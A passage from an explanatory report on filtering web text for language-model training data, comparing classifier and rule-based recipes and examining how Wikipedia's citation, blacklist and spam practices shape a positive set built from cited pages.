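| C4 rules, Gopher repetition rules, mixed classifier | 35.9 | 32.7 | 62.5 | 5.4 |
| C4 rules, Gopher language rules, mixed classifier | 36.7 | 32.3 | 62.9 | 4.9 |
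| C4 line rules, Gopher language rules, mixed classifier | 36.4 | 32.3 | 63.2 | 6.4 |
| Custom rules, perplexity cutoff, reference classifier | 35.8 | 30.1 | 59.6 | 10.0 |
| Custom rules, perplexity cutoff, Gopher repetition rules, reference classifier | 35.9 | 30.0 | 59.2 | 9.3 |

The two recipes with the reference classifier averaged 35.8 and 35.9, within the other six recipes' range of 35.3 to 36.7. The best recipe for RedPajama-V2 reached 37.6 without any classifier, by removing near-duplicates and applying all the Gopher rules. It used only the most recent of the nine crawls, though. The C4 rules alone averaged 36.8 on that crawl and 35.3 on all nine, a difference of 1.5 points, which is slightly more than the gap between the best and worst of those eight recipes.

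The table also doesn't isolate the classifier's effect, because no two corpora in it went through identical steps except for the classifier. Both recipes that include the classifier also use custom rules about word counts and line lengths, along with a perplexity cutoff. The other six all use some version of the C4 rules, which the first two lack.

Comparing the rows can be misleading, because the gap in CoQA scores more likely comes from the C4 rules than from the reference classifier. The models trained with the classifier scored 10.0 and 9.3, against 4.9 to 6.6 for the rest. But the models that Weber and colleagues trained on the single crawl without C4 rules scored between 11.3 and 12.5, and none of those used the classifier. With C4 rules, the score on that crawl fell to 5.8.

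The same problem affects a larger experiment in which the classifier appears to do better. Weber and colleagues trained models with 1.6 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens each. The model whose data had passed the reference classifier and the full Gopher rules averaged 50.0 across ten benchmarks. A model whose data was filtered with the mixed classifier, C4 rules and only some of the Gopher rules averaged 47.9, and one trained on RefinedWeb, a corpus filtered mainly with rules, averaged 52.0. The advantage over the mixed classifier comes entirely from CoQA, where the scores were 43.7 and 22.1. On the other nine benchmarks, the model using the reference classifier averaged 50.7 and the one using the mixed classifier averaged 50.8. Weber and colleagues attribute the better result to the full Gopher rules.

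Filtering with the reference classifier may lower scores on HellaSwag and PIQA. Weber and colleagues tested 19 corpora with the small models, and the three corpora that had passed the reference classifier had the three lowest scores on both benchmarks. These were the last two in the table and the Common Crawl part of RedPajama-V1. The larger model trained on pages that had passed the classifier also scored lower than the one trained on pages filtered with the mixed classifier, by 5.7 points on HellaSwag and 3.9 on PIQA.

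The reference classifier is the only quality filter listed for all four of these corpora, so it is a natural candidate for the cause. AboutMe offers the plausible explanation that reference classifiers give low scores to pages about homes, repairs and crafts, from which a model might learn how everyday objects behave. A controlled experiment could test this by adding those pages back and retraining the model.

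### Which positive examples help

*DataComp-LM* comes closer to a controlled comparison. It used the same classifier design, negative examples and share of pages kept each time, and changed only the positive examples. For each positive set, it trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 138 billion tokens from the top-scoring tenth of pages. It then tested the models on CORE, a group of 22 tasks where 0 means guessing and 100 means perfect answers, and on MMLU, a four-choice exam covering many subjects, where guessing scores about 25.

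The last row of the table comes from a separate experiment in the same project, with the same training settings but no classifier.

| Positive set | CORE | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and Reddit explanations | 41.0 | 29.2 |
| GPT-3-style mix of Wikipedia articles, Reddit-linked pages and books | 37.5 | 24.4 |
| Wikipedia articles | 35.7 | 27.0 |
| Pages linked from Reddit | 34.7 | 25.0 |
| No classifier | 38.3 | 25.4 |

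The choice of positive examples changed the CORE score by more than six points, and only one of the four sets beat using no classifier. Training the classifier on Wikipedia articles helped slightly on MMLU but lowered the CORE score by 2.6 points. A filter trained on text that almost everyone would call good can therefore make a model worse on a broad set of tasks.

The sets tested did not include pages cited by Wikipedia. The closest equivalent, pages linked from Reddit, had the lowest CORE score. These are also outside pages that members of a large online community chose to link to, but the two communities link for different reasons, so the score is only indirect evidence about citations. In AboutMe, both kinds of classifier ranked news at the top, but software sites were among the five topics that the Reddit-based classifier kept at the highest rates and were not in the top ten for WIKIREFS.

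*DataComp-LM* also tested links as a separate sign of quality, using PageRank, which ranks a site highly if many other highly ranked sites link to it. The study divided its pages into five groups by the PageRank of their site and trained a smaller model on each group. These models scored between 26.1 and 27.3 on CORE, while a model trained on a random sample of all the pages scored 27.8.

Another comparison includes the reference classifier, but only as part of a complete pipeline. Using models with 1.4 billion parameters, *DataComp-LM* compared the Common Crawl part of RedPajama-V1, which had passed the classifier, with C4, which had passed only simple rules. RedPajama-V1 scored 24.0 and C4 scored 23.7. Both corpora use Common Crawl's own extracted text, which *DataComp-LM* found to be worse for training than text from better extraction tools, so extraction gave neither an advantage. The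 corpora also differ in crawls and deduplication, and the gap of 0.3 points may be chance. The project's best corpus, filtered with the instructions and Reddit explanations, scored 31.1.

### Removing bad pages or finding good ones

A filter often doesn't work by finding more text like its positive examples, which helps make sense of these results. Nait Saada and colleagues explain why in a paper first titled *The Data-Quality Illusion*. They trained models with 350 million parameters on web pages chosen with several positive sets, making the filter stricter each time. The sets included question-and-answer collections, mathematical web pages and a science exam, but none came from Wikipedia's citations.

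For most of the sets, stricter filtering improved the models' answers on the exam. With the mathematical pages, the answers got worse again once the filter became too strict, probably because the remaining text was too specialised. The researchers also measured how well each model predicted the positive set itself. Surprisingly, as the filter got stricter, prediction improved at first and then got worse for every set except the exam. For two of the sets, models trained on the most strictly filtered pages predicted the positive examples less well than a model trained on unfiltered pages.

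The mathematics of the filter explains part of this. Write r(x) for p₊(x) / p₋(x), the ratio of probabilities that determines a text's score. A filter keeps the web pages for which r(x) is at least some value τ. The pages it keeps still occur in the proportions of the web, so among them the probability of a text is proportional to p₋(x). Since p₋(x) = p₊(x) / r(x), this can also be written as

p_kept(x) ∝ p₊(x) / r(x), for r(x) ≥ τ.

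A reference classifier removes low-scoring pages from the web, but the mix of pages it keeps can still be far from the mix that Wikipedia cites. Compared with the positive set, the kept pages contain too little of the text that is much more common in the positive set than on the web, and too much of the text that scores just above the cutoff. If an ideal classifier is trained on equal numbers of positive and negative examples, a text that scores 0.25 is one third as common in the positive set as on the web, and a text that scores 0.9 is nine times as common. With a cutoff of 0.25, texts at the cutoff are therefore 27 times as common among the kept pages as texts scoring 0.9, relative to their shares in the positive set.

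Nait Saada and colleagues compared this with importance sampling, a method that tries to reproduce the proportions of the positive set. When the positive set was OpenOrca, a collection of questions with machine-written answers, importance sampling produced models that predicted OpenOrca better, but the ordinary filter produced models that scored higher on the exam. In another experiment, they used the filter to build a large positive set out of web pages. A model trained directly on that set scored 50.1%. When they used the set as positive examples for a second round of filtering, a model trained on the result scored 53.8%.

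They conclude that such filters are mainly useful for removing bad pages at scale, and they advise against using them to select a small "golden" subset. If this holds for pages cited by Wikipedia, a reference classifier would help mostly by discarding product lists and similar text, which random crawls contain in large amounts. Simple rules also remove much of that text, which would explain why RedPajama's Common Crawl text scored almost the same as C4. The classifier's low scores for blogs and craft sites would then be a side effect with little benefit to the model.

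### The case for the citation label

The reference classifier still has advantages, and the most obvious is its low cost. RedPajama's builders didn't have to run a large language model over a sample of the web or pay anyone to rate text.

The label also comes from human judgments made for a purpose unrelated to language models. Each citation records an editor's decision to rely on a page, and millions of such decisions cover far more subjects than a handful of hired raters could judge. No single set of rating instructions determines the result. Even the preference for news is partly reasonable, since news reports contain names, dates and events that a developer may want a model to know.

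The citation label doesn't depend on language models, which has become more unusual. *MiniCPM4* (2025), which describes a family of small models and their training data, reports that developers now choose positive examples mainly through language-model scores or manual curation. If a language model grades the pages, any bias in its scores could pass to later models trained on the pages it selects. Such graders can also respond to style, as Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz found with their rewritten pages. Citations offer an outside check because they identify positive examples without a model scoring the pages.

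Independence alone doesn't make a label useful for training. *DataComp-LM* found that human judgements of quality had only limited value for identifying good training data. The three weaker positive sets in its comparison all came from human writing or human choices, but the winning set also relied partly on people, since half of it was the explanations from Reddit.

The difference may come from what people were judging. Users of that Reddit forum vote on whether an answer explains something well, which is close to what a developer wants a model to do. An editor adding a citation only has to decide whether the page supports a statement in the article.

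## What Wikipedia's rules on sources and links certify

A Wikipedia citation ties a page to a particular statement. Wikipedia's verifiability policy requires editors to cite a source for every quotation and for any other material that someone has challenged or is likely to challenge. The source must be reliable and directly support the material. According to Wikipedia's "directly supports" page, direct support means that the information is explicitly present in the source, so that the editor isn't adding a conclusion of their own.

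A Wikipedia article on a village cricket club might state that the pavilion opened in 1931 and cite a history column in the local newspaper. The column meets the policy if it gives that year and the newspaper is a reliable source for local history. The rest of the column may be badly written or mostly about another club, but editors have no reason to judge it because the article doesn't depend on it.

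A source's reliability also depends on the statement it supports. Under Wikipedia's guideline on reliable sources, editors should consider the work, its author and its publisher, and whether all three suit the claim. A fan magazine may be good enough to support the date of a concert but not a claim about the singer's medical history. An editor could therefore accept a page as a source in one article and remove it from another.

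Most edits to the English Wikipedia go live as soon as the editor saves them, so few citations are checked before they appear. Other editors may later open the cited page and remove or replace the link. If they dispute the statement, the person who wants to keep it has to show that a source supports it.

A citation in a Wikipedia dump proves only that someone added the link, the software accepted the edit, and the link was still there on the date of the dump. The cited page probably supports the statement, but how likely that is depends on who has read the article since. Hundreds of editors may have argued over the footnotes in an article about a recent election, while an article on an obscure moth may have had no critical reader except its author. The dump doesn't record how many people checked a footnote.

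### Rules for other links and for the people who add them

Wikipedia has a separate guideline for external links, which it defines as links that are not citations. An official website listed at the end of an article must be the subject's own, but it doesn't have to be accurate or independent.

Other guidelines concern the person adding the link. Under Wikipedia's conflict of interest guideline, people should not edit in their own interests or in those of their family, friends, clients or employers. Having a conflict of interest describes a person's situation, not their honesty. People with a conflict should declare it and propose changes on the article's discussion page. They may cite their own published work in moderation if it is relevant and meets the rules on sources. The spam guideline covers links that people add for promotion, including citation spam, which means citing a source to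 promote its site or author rather than to support the article.

A citation can meet one of these rules and break another. Suppose a dentist adds a true sentence about tooth enamel to an article and cites her own clinic's blog, which directly supports it. Another editor could still remove the link, either because a clinic's blog is a weak source for a medical claim or because the dentist profits from the publicity. If a stranger had added the link, only the first objection would apply, even though the blog page's address and text would be the same. The article's edit history would show who added the link, but a dump of current articles omits that history.

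### Grades for frequently discussed sources

Since 2018, editors have used Wikipedia's perennial sources list, *Reliable sources/Perennial sources*, to record the outcomes of recurring arguments about particular publications. The list is an information page, not a policy. It covers only sources that have come up repeatedly, so most websites, including most small newspapers, are missing from it, and their absence counts neither for nor against them.

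| Status | What it means for editors | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Generally reliable | Suitable for most statements in the source's field | *The New York Times*, *The Guardian* |
| No consensus | Depends on the statement and the context | *China Daily*, *National Review* |
| Generally unreliable | Normally to be avoided | *Daily Kos*, Discogs |
| Deprecated | Generally prohibited, with narrow exceptions | *Daily Mail*, RT |
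| Blacklisted | The software refuses new links | Natural News, ZoomInfo |

The last row, blacklisting, is a mark that editors add to one of the other grades, according to Wikipedia's instructions for maintaining the list. An entry can therefore be both deprecated and blacklisted, as Breitbart News is. Wikipedia's deprecated sources page describes the two as separate mechanisms. Deprecation follows a request for comment, a public discussion in which editors weigh whether a source is trustworthy. Editors can still technically save a link to a deprecated source, though for many such sites they first see a warning. Blacklisting is mainly a defence against spam, and editors cannot save a link to a blacklisted site.

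Many grades apply to only part of a publication's output. The list rates the technology site CNET as generally reliable up to October 2020, when a marketing company bought it. There is no consensus on the next two years, and CNET counts as generally unreliable from November 2022, when it began publishing machine-written articles with many errors. The *New York Post* has a higher grade for entertainment than for other subjects. Fox News counts as generally unreliable on politics and science, but that grade doesn't extend to its other subjects or to the websites of local Fox stations. A builder who gave each site a single grade would misclassify many of these pages.

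Editors can also make procedural mistakes. In 2019 they deprecated a group of sites associated with Russian disinformation in Ukraine, some of which, including the broadcaster 112 Ukraine, then moved on to blacklisting. According to Wikipedia's perennial sources list, participants in a 2020 discussion pointed out that nobody had explicitly discussed 112 Ukraine in 2019. They reached a rough consensus to rate it "generally unreliable", a milder grade.

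The grades concern accuracy and editorial standards, which a reference classifier can't measure. The *Daily Mail* became the first deprecated source in 2017 because editors considered its fact-checking poor and some of its stories invented. Its reports use ordinary news vocabulary, so a classifier that works on single words would probably score them much like reports from a top-graded newspaper.

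Each language edition of Wikipedia also makes its own decisions about sources. In 2022, the Russian, Arabic, Spanish, Portuguese and Vietnamese editions still cited pro-Russian disinformation sites that were on the English Wikipedia's blacklist.

### How the spam blacklist works

Software enforces the spam blacklist, unlike the rules on sources and conflicts of interest, which people enforce. The list consists of address patterns written as regular expressions, a notation for describing text. The pattern `cheapwatches\.example`, for instance, would match every page on that invented site, including any on a subdomain such as "shop". The backslash marks the dot as an ordinary dot. A narrower pattern can match a single folder or page, and a broader one can match many similarly named sites.

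An edit to the English Wikipedia has to pass two such lists. Its own administrators maintain the local one. The global list is on Meta-Wiki, where Wikimedia projects coordinate their work, and applies to all of them. According to a sample error message in the documentation for MediaWiki, the software behind Wikipedia, most blocking comes from the global list, so a refusal doesn't necessarily mean that the wiki being edited chose to ban the site. The software reloads the lists every 10 to 15 minutes. Older MediaWiki notes describe the global list as comparatively conservative, with only trusted administrators able to change it. This caution makes sense because a badly written pattern would interrupt editing on hundreds of wikis at once. Administrators can also block entire domains through a simpler list that needs no patterns.

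When someone tries to save an edit, the software takes these steps:

1. It collects all the external links in the new version of the page.
2. It sets aside the links that were already in the previous version.
3. It sets aside any link that matches the whitelist, a list of permitted exceptions.
4. It compares the remaining links with the patterns on both blacklists.
5. If any link matches, it refuses the whole edit, shows the editor an error message and records the attempt in a log.

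The whitelist allows an article about a blacklisted company to link to the company's own "about" page while the rest of the site stays blocked. Administrators can use the log to see whether someone keeps trying to add a site. They also keep a written record of the patterns they add, usually with a link to the request, so that others can find out why a site is on the list. According to MediaWiki's documentation, by default bots can override the check.

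Any editor can propose a site for the local list on the list's discussion page, and an administrator then decides. The usual evidence is that one or more accounts have added links to the site across many articles despite warnings. Requests for removal go through the same page. According to Wikipedia's spam blacklist page, the list can also include sites that people abuse for shock effect, sites that editors agreed to list after a separate discussion, and services that redirect one address to another, which spammers could otherwise use to hide a blocked site.

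Existing links to a site stay after it is blacklisted, until editors or bots delete them, because the software checks only newly added links. A dump from the day after a listing could therefore contain thousands of addresses that ordinary editors can no longer add. If a vandal then deleted a paragraph containing one of these links, an editor who pasted the paragraph back would get the error message.

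Passing the check is also weak evidence in a site's favour. The software compares addresses with known patterns and does not analyse the linked page, so a newly registered domain passes unless a broad pattern matches it.

### The 2026 decision on archive.today

The community's decision on archive.today shows how these mechanisms work together. The service saves copies of web pages on request and is unrelated to the better-known Internet Archive. It had almost 690,000 uses on the English Wikipedia, according to *English Wikipedia deprecates archive.today after DDoS against blog, altered content* (Mitchsavl, 2026), an article in Wikipedia's community newspaper.

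In January 2026 archive.today's operator added a script to the page where visitors prove they are human. The script made each visitor's browser send repeated requests to a small blog whose owner had investigated who ran the service. This is a distributed denial-of-service attack, which tries to overload a site with traffic from many computers. On 7 February Wikipedia editors opened a request for comment on what to do about Wikipedia's links to archive.today. The main argument for keeping them was that archive.today held the only surviving copy of many sources.

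On 18 February evidence emerged that the operator had also altered some saved pages, replacing an alias with the name of the blog's owner. *Hundreds of thousands of links*, from heise online, reports evidence that the purpose was to discredit the blogger. On 20 February the discussion among more than 200 editors closed with a consensus to deprecate archive.today, remove the links to it, and eventually add it to the spam blacklist. Some press reports described the decision as an immediate blacklisting.

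The French Wikipedia put the service on its local blacklist. On Meta-Wiki, an administrator declined to blacklist it globally, because so many wikis used it that the English Wikipedia's decision alone was not sufficient. The administrator suggested holding a global request for comment next.

The English Wikipedia had changed its policy on archive.today before. It blacklisted the site in 2013, after an unapproved bot had been adding links to it, and reversed the decision in 2016. The dump that RedPajama's builders used in 2023 came from after the reversal, when editors could add these links again. Whether an address appears in a positive set can thus depend on the year of the dump, even if the page itself never changes.

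In the comments under the article, Mitchsavl argued that editors could no longer trust an operator willing to modify archives, and cited the external links guideline, which advises against linking to sites with malicious scripts. One reader replied that there was a single known case of tampering, in unusual circumstances. Both arguments were about whether to trust the archive, and the text of an individual page offers little evidence of that. Nobody in this dispute objected to the prose of the saved pages, which were copies of other people's work.

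### Why nofollow does not bind a corpus builder

Search engines commonly treat a link as a vote for the page it leads to, so people who want a higher ranking have a reason to plant links on popular websites. In 2005 Google introduced the attribute `rel="nofollow"`, originally to combat spam in blog comments. A website adds the attribute to the code of a link, and search engines that respect it leave the link out of their ranking calculations. The English Wikipedia has applied nofollow to its outgoing links since 2007. Since March 2020, Google has treated the attribute as a hint for crawling and indexing rather than an instruction.

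Nofollow makes a Wikipedia link less valuable to someone who cares about search rankings, but readers can still click the link and corpus builders can still use it.

A builder who works from a dump probably won't encounter the nofollow attribute. The dump contains articles in wikitext, the markup that editors type, where a link is an address in brackets or in a field of a citation form. MediaWiki adds nofollow later, when it converts the wikitext into a web page. A builder who crawled the finished pages would see the attribute, but it is a signal to search engines about ranking and doesn't restrict other uses of the address.

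Obeying nofollow wouldn't produce a better positive set either. MediaWiki adds the attribute automatically, regardless of merit, so links to a medical journal and to a clinic's advertisement both have it. Excluding every nofollow link would leave almost no positive examples.

### What a list of addresses can distinguish

RedPajama's builders began their positive set with 38 million addresses from a Wikipedia dump. An address alone doesn't show which statement the page supports, when someone added the link, or whether it was a citation at all. The wikitext contains more information. Editors can enclose a citation in "ref" tags, as described in Wikipedia's citing sources guideline, and a program can use these tags to separate most footnotes from other links. Wikimedia also publishes a table of the external links on each page, which is easier to process but doesn't record whether a link was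 in a footnote.

The table below sets out five difficult cases and what a builder could tell about each from the address.

| Case | What the address shows | What else a builder would need |
|---|---|---|
| Propaganda site cited for its own claims | The site, but not why an editor cited it | The sentence in the article |
| Company page cited for a founding date | The site, but not the role of the link | The link's position and the sentence |
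| Deprecated source not yet removed | The site, which the builder can look up | The topic, the date and the sentence |
| Page that changed after an editor cited it | Nothing about the change | The date of citation and an old copy |
| Archive copy | The archive, and often the original address and date | A reason to trust the archive |

An article about a false rumour may need to cite the site that spread it. According to Wikipedia's perennial sources list, editors deprecated Occupy Democrats, a partisan American site, in 2018, so articles can't cite it for facts but can still cite it for its opinions. Such a citation is evidence that the site made a claim, but the claim may be false. If the cited page enters a positive set, the classifier still learns from its words as it would from those of a court report.

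Wikipedia allows articles to cite a company's own website for uncontroversial facts about the company, as long as the claims aren't unduly self-serving. A brewery's website, for example, may be the best available source for the year the brewery was founded. The citation supports only that year, but the positive example contains the whole page, which may include 600 words of sales copy. The article may also link to the same page as the brewery's official website. A list of unique addresses would show the page once, without recording that it was both a citation and an official link.

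Deprecated sources are easier to spot, since a builder can compare each address with the published grades. The median lifespan of a citation on the English Wikipedia fell by more than two-thirds after editors deprecated or blacklisted its source, but some links remain for years. A *Daily Mail* citation in a 2023 dump may be a footnote from 2012 that nobody has replaced, or a legitimate citation in an article about the newspaper itself. A builder has to check the article to tell which, because the address doesn't show it.

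Changed pages are harder to detect. A local theatre might let its domain lapse, and a gambling company might buy it and put its own text at the old address. The footnote would stay in the article until someone noticed. RedPajama's builders downloaded their pages in 2023, so their examples could include text that no Wikipedia editor had seen. Citations often record when an editor last checked the page.

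Editors who notice such a takeover can mark the address as "usurped" in the citation. MediaWiki then links readers only to the archived copy, but the old address remains in the wikitext. A builder who extracts addresses from the wikitext would collect the gambling site, while one who uses the table of external links would not, because that table is based on the links shown on the finished page. Two builders working from the same day's data could therefore end up with different positive sets without making any deliberate choice about quality.

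Archived copies protect against such changes. According to Wikipedia's help page on the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's collection of saved pages, a citation can include the original address, the address of a saved copy, and a note on whether the original still works. One source then adds two addresses to the list, and if the builder downloads both, the same article may enter the positive set twice. A Wayback Machine address usually contains a 14-digit date and time followed by the original address, so the builder can tell which page the editor cited and when the archive saved it.

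Addresses from archive.today don't always contain these details, because the service also issues short codes. An automatic download might also return the service's human-verification page instead of the saved article. Even a successful download is reliable only if the archive hasn't altered the page. A builder who fetched one of the altered copies would have received text that differed from the cited source, with no sign of the change in the address.

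## Citation spam and planted links on Wikipedia

A Wikipedia dump shows which pages editors have linked to, but not why. Some people add links to promote a business, a cause or their own work. How long those links last matters most to a corpus builder, because a link deleted before the dump can't enter a positive set.

### Citation spam and other doubtful references

WikiProject Spam is a group of volunteers who look for promotional material on Wikipedia. In *Earn $$$ free pharm4cy WORK FROM HOME replica watches ViAgRa!!!*, Mabeenot (2011) reports that they try to remove advertisements disguised as articles, unwanted external links, and promotional references, which are known as citation spam.

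Wikipedia allows honest self-citation in moderation. For example, a hydrologist who has published a paper about a river flood might cite it once, in the article about that flood, to support the height of the water, and declare that she wrote it. She would be adding citation spam if she cited it in thirty articles about rivers that the paper barely mentions.

Paid editing means editing for a client or employer. A paid editor may still add a good reference, such as a newspaper report that fully supports the sentence. Some marketers now sell Wikipedia citations as a way to become visible in chatbots. On an undated sales page, enso.bot reports that three of its nine clients began to appear in answers from ChatGPT and Perplexity within six weeks of getting a citation. These are the seller's own figures, with no comparison to similar businesses that had no citation. Six weeks is short for training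 and releasing a new model, so any real effect probably came from chatbots searching the web. Enso.bot also says, without giving data, that about 1% of edits made just to acquire a link survive.

Other editors cite poor sources in good faith. A scientific paper may look sound when an editor cites it, and the journal may retract it years later because of errors or misconduct. In *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia*, Shi, Yu and colleagues (2025) identified 1,181 citations of retracted papers on the English Wikipedia. Editors had added 51.5% of them before the retraction, when there was no notice to see.

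Language models are another source of bad citations. When asked for a paragraph with sources, a model may produce a convincing title, author and address for a work that doesn't exist. An editor who pastes the paragraph into an article without checking it isn't promoting anything, but readers can't verify what it says. An invented address usually leads nowhere, so a corpus builder gets no page to download. If the model attaches a real address to a false claim, the builder gets a page that doesn't support the sentence citing it.

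### How quickly editors remove crude spam

Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania published the first detailed measurements of link spam on Wikipedia. *Link Spamming Wikipedia for Profit* (2011) examined how many people see a spam link before it disappears, which depends on how long the link lasts and how many visitors the article has. According to the paper, spammers of the time relied on links staying up long enough to collect views, and this failed because Wikipedia's editors were diligent.

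The Signpost's *Recent research* (2011), a column in Wikipedia's community newspaper, describes successive checks on spam links that researchers identified. The spam blacklist, which then held about 17,000 patterns, stops some links before they appear. Volunteers who patrol new edits, often with software, may react within seconds. Editors who follow changes to the article through a personal watchlist may take minutes or days. After that, removal depends on a reader noticing the link.

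In July 2010 someone added crude advertising links to popular Wikipedia articles, and editors traced them to a university researcher. In an interview with The Signpost (2010), the researcher described an economic study of how many people see a spam link, click on it and buy something. Many editors resented the experiment. Wikipedia banned the researcher until its arbitration committee lifted the ban, and the case influenced the research guidelines that a Wikimedia Foundation committee drafted later that year.

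*Spamming for Science*, by West, Hayati and colleagues, appears to report the same experiment. The researchers used three accounts to add 341 links to a fake online pharmacy that couldn't take payments. The links lasted 93 seconds on average. About 14,000 people viewed the articles while the links were up, and the links led to 6,307 visits to the pharmacy and eight attempted purchases worth $1,940. The university's ethics board approved the work only after it had taken place.

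A mean can mislead when a few cases last much longer than the rest. For this reason, a study of vandalism on 100 random articles, published in The Signpost (2009), treated the mean correction time as meaningless and used the median. The problem is smaller in the pharmacy experiment, where the 341 links stayed up for a mean of 93 seconds. Together they were up for less than nine hours, so no single link can have lasted longer than that.

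These were conspicuous advertisements on busy articles, so we can infer little from the result about ordinary footnotes. In a more relevant companion paper from 2011, *Autonomous Link Spam Detection in Purely Collaborative Environments*, West, Agrawal and colleagues recorded 238,371 links as people added them to the English Wikipedia in February and March of that year. To find spam, they looked for edits that a trusted editor had undone with "rollback", a quick tool reserved for plainly unproductive changes. They kept only edits that added one link and changed nothing else of substance, which left 1,095 spam links. For comparison, they took 4,867 links added by editors with rollback rights.

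| Characteristic | Spam links | Links from trusted editors |
|---|---|---|
| Added in citation format | 8.3% | 53.9% |
| Added by the person behind all recent links to that site | 40% | 15% |
| Median number of links to the site from the rest of the web | about 20 | about 850 |
| Linked page contains the title of the Wikipedia article | 33.8% | 37.3% |
| Marketing language on the linked page, relative to trusted links | 1.03 | 1.00 |

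Few of the spam links were citations. Spammers may have rarely used footnotes, or editors may have rarely recognised promotional footnotes as spam. The data can't distinguish between these explanations, because a link counted as spam only if a trusted editor had noticed it and considered it blatant. For the same reason, the 1,095 links don't show how common spam was.

The second row shows why editors can't identify citation spam from a pattern of edits alone. An editor who adds every recent link to a site may own the site or may be the only volunteer writing about a small subject. The researchers also warn against assuming that whoever adds a spam link runs the site, since that person may support a cause.

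The text of the linked pages hardly differed between the two groups. Spam pages used only slightly more commercial language, and measures based on page content were the least useful for detecting spam. The most useful measure was the number of other websites linking to the site, which a reference classifier doesn't use. This suggests that a reference classifier would have trouble distinguishing planted pages from honestly cited ones. The comparison is limited because the researchers used simple measures, such as average word length and a list of marketing terms, while a fastText classifier gives a weight to every word.

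The researchers used these and other characteristics to build a program that caught 64% of the spam links while wrongly flagging 0.5% of the good ones. It ran on the English Wikipedia, where it ranked new links so that volunteers could check the most suspicious first.

### How long poor sources last

Baigutanova, Myung and colleagues (2023), in *Longitudinal Assessment of Reference Quality on Wikipedia*, followed references on the English Wikipedia from 2010 to 2020. They used two samples, one of 20,000 random articles and one of the 10,000 most viewed. They counted a source as risky if editors had deprecated or blacklisted it, which by September 2021 applied to 54 web domains. Their measure of reference risk for one version of an article is

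RR = x / N,

where N is the number of citations and x is the number that point to a risky source. An article with 50 citations, one of them to a deprecated site, has a reference risk of 0.02, or 2%.

The average stayed below 1% in both samples throughout the decade. In the random sample it began to fall in 2018, the year editors started the perennial sources list. The share of all articles that cited at least one of the 54 domains fell from 0.95% before the list existed to 0.17% in March 2022, which is still about 11,000 of 6.5 million articles. Editors also added many missing citations over the decade, and the share of sentences lacking a needed citation fell by about 20 percentage points.

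Baigutanova and colleagues describe their risk figures as a lower bound, because the list covers only a small fraction of unreliable sources. They also didn't check whether any source supported the sentence that cited it.

To find out whether classifying a source speeds up its removal, the researchers compared how long links to risky sources lasted in the year before and the year after classification. The median lifespan fell from 146 days to 45. The longest-lasting quarter of links stayed up for more than 248 days before classification and more than 176 days after, so the list seems to have helped most with links that editors could find and replace quickly. The true lifespans may be longer, because links that nobody has removed have no removal date and the study covered only one year on each side of classification. The researchers left the *Daily Mail* and *The Sun* out of the main analysis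 because editors had repeatedly discussed the status of both newspapers.

The most viewed articles had better references than random ones. Baigutanova and colleagues calculated that the odds of reference risk falling over the decade were 9.61 times as high for the most viewed articles as for random ones. Part of this gap probably arises because articles with no risky references at the start could not improve and were counted as failures. Short articles with few references are more likely to start with none that are risky. It is more certain that the most viewed articles did better than by how much, because they also had lower average risk.

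Citations of retracted papers lasted far longer than citations of deprecated websites. Shi and colleagues found that editors had noted the retraction from the start in 28.4% of these citations. The other 71.6% needed correcting: editors had added some before the retraction, and had added the rest, 20.1% of the total, afterwards without a warning. The citations that needed correcting stayed uncorrected for a median of 3.68 years.

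The researchers counted a citation as corrected if an editor removed it or added a visible warning to the article's text. A notice that appeared only in the reference list didn't count. Some corrected citations therefore still have links in the dump, because adding a warning doesn't remove the paper's address.

Editors made corrections sooner when RetractionBot had flagged the paper. This program marks retracted papers in Wikipedia's reference lists, but an editor has to decide what to do with the sentence that cites the paper. Editors took longer to correct citations of papers that were heavily cited in academic journals, perhaps because they hesitated to challenge a source that looked authoritative.

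A bad citation can go unnoticed even in a widely read article. By October 2024, articles that cited retracted papers without mentioning the retraction had received more than 250 million views in total. Few of those readers would have opened the papers. Baigutanova and colleagues quote an estimate that 0.3% of visitors to a page click on a citation. At that rate, an article with ten visitors a day would get about one click a month on all its references combined.

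### The Pravda network on Wikipedia

The Pravda network is a group of news sites that republish material from pro-Russian Telegram channels, Russian state media and other sources in many languages. Viginum, a French government agency that monitors foreign interference online, exposed it in February 2024. The network shares only its name, which means "truth", with the Soviet-era newspaper. CheckFirst's *“Pravda” Network* connects it to TigerWeb, an IT company based in Crimea.

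In March 2025, CheckFirst, a Finnish company that studies disinformation, and the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, published a count of Wikipedia links to the Pravda network. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* reports 1,907 links to 162 of the network's websites, on 1,672 pages in 44 language editions.

| Language edition | Links | Share of total |
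|---|---|---|
| Russian | 922 | 48.3% |
| Ukrainian | 580 | 30.4% |
| English | 133 | 7.0% |
| French | 28 | 1.5% |
| Bashkir | 28 | 1.5% |
| Chinese | 25 | 1.3% |
| Tatar | 25 | 1.3% |
| German | 19 | 1.0% |
| Polish | 17 | 0.9% |
| The other 35 editions together | 130 | 6.8% |

The numbers for individual languages may be slightly off. DFRLab gives 922 as the number of Russian links in one place and as the number of Russian pages in another, and does the same with the Ukrainian figure. The whole collection has only 235 more links than pages, so this inconsistency can't change the counts much.

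The most frequently linked site was crimea-news.com, which DFRLab identifies as the first version of the network. Other frequently linked sites covered Ukraine. Some links in the English edition led to newer sites such as pravda-en.com. Many of the citing articles were biographies of politicians, soldiers and cultural figures, or chronologies of the war. In the Russian edition, the articles also covered regional elections and local politics.

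DFRLab argues that the linked material was "strategically utilized" to shape the record of the war. It points out that the number of links grew rapidly after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, with peaks in certain months, and that biographies in several languages used the same sources.

The same pattern could have arisen without a plan. The war created thousands of new events for volunteers to write about, and a network that constantly publishes about them is easy to find in a search. Biographies in different languages often share sources because editors translate articles. If the count covers only links that were still present in early 2025, earlier deletions would also make the growth look steeper than it was.

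The Ukrainian articles are the hardest to fit into a Kremlin campaign. According to DFRLab, they focused on Russian military losses and attacks, and used words such as "invasion" and "war" where the Russian edition was less direct. Someone working for the network would have little reason to write such articles. A Ukrainian volunteer looking for a local report from occupied Crimea might well have cited crimea-news.com without knowing who ran it. This explanation covers a large share of the links, but it doesn't rule out planted links elsewhere.

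The published data don't show who added the links or why. Some editors may have cited a site in order to refute it or to describe the network itself. On X, DFRLab found that users writing Community Notes, which are short corrections attached to other people's posts, mostly linked to Pravda sites to debunk them. The data also don't show whether other Wikipedia editors recognised the sites and kept the links, or never looked at them.

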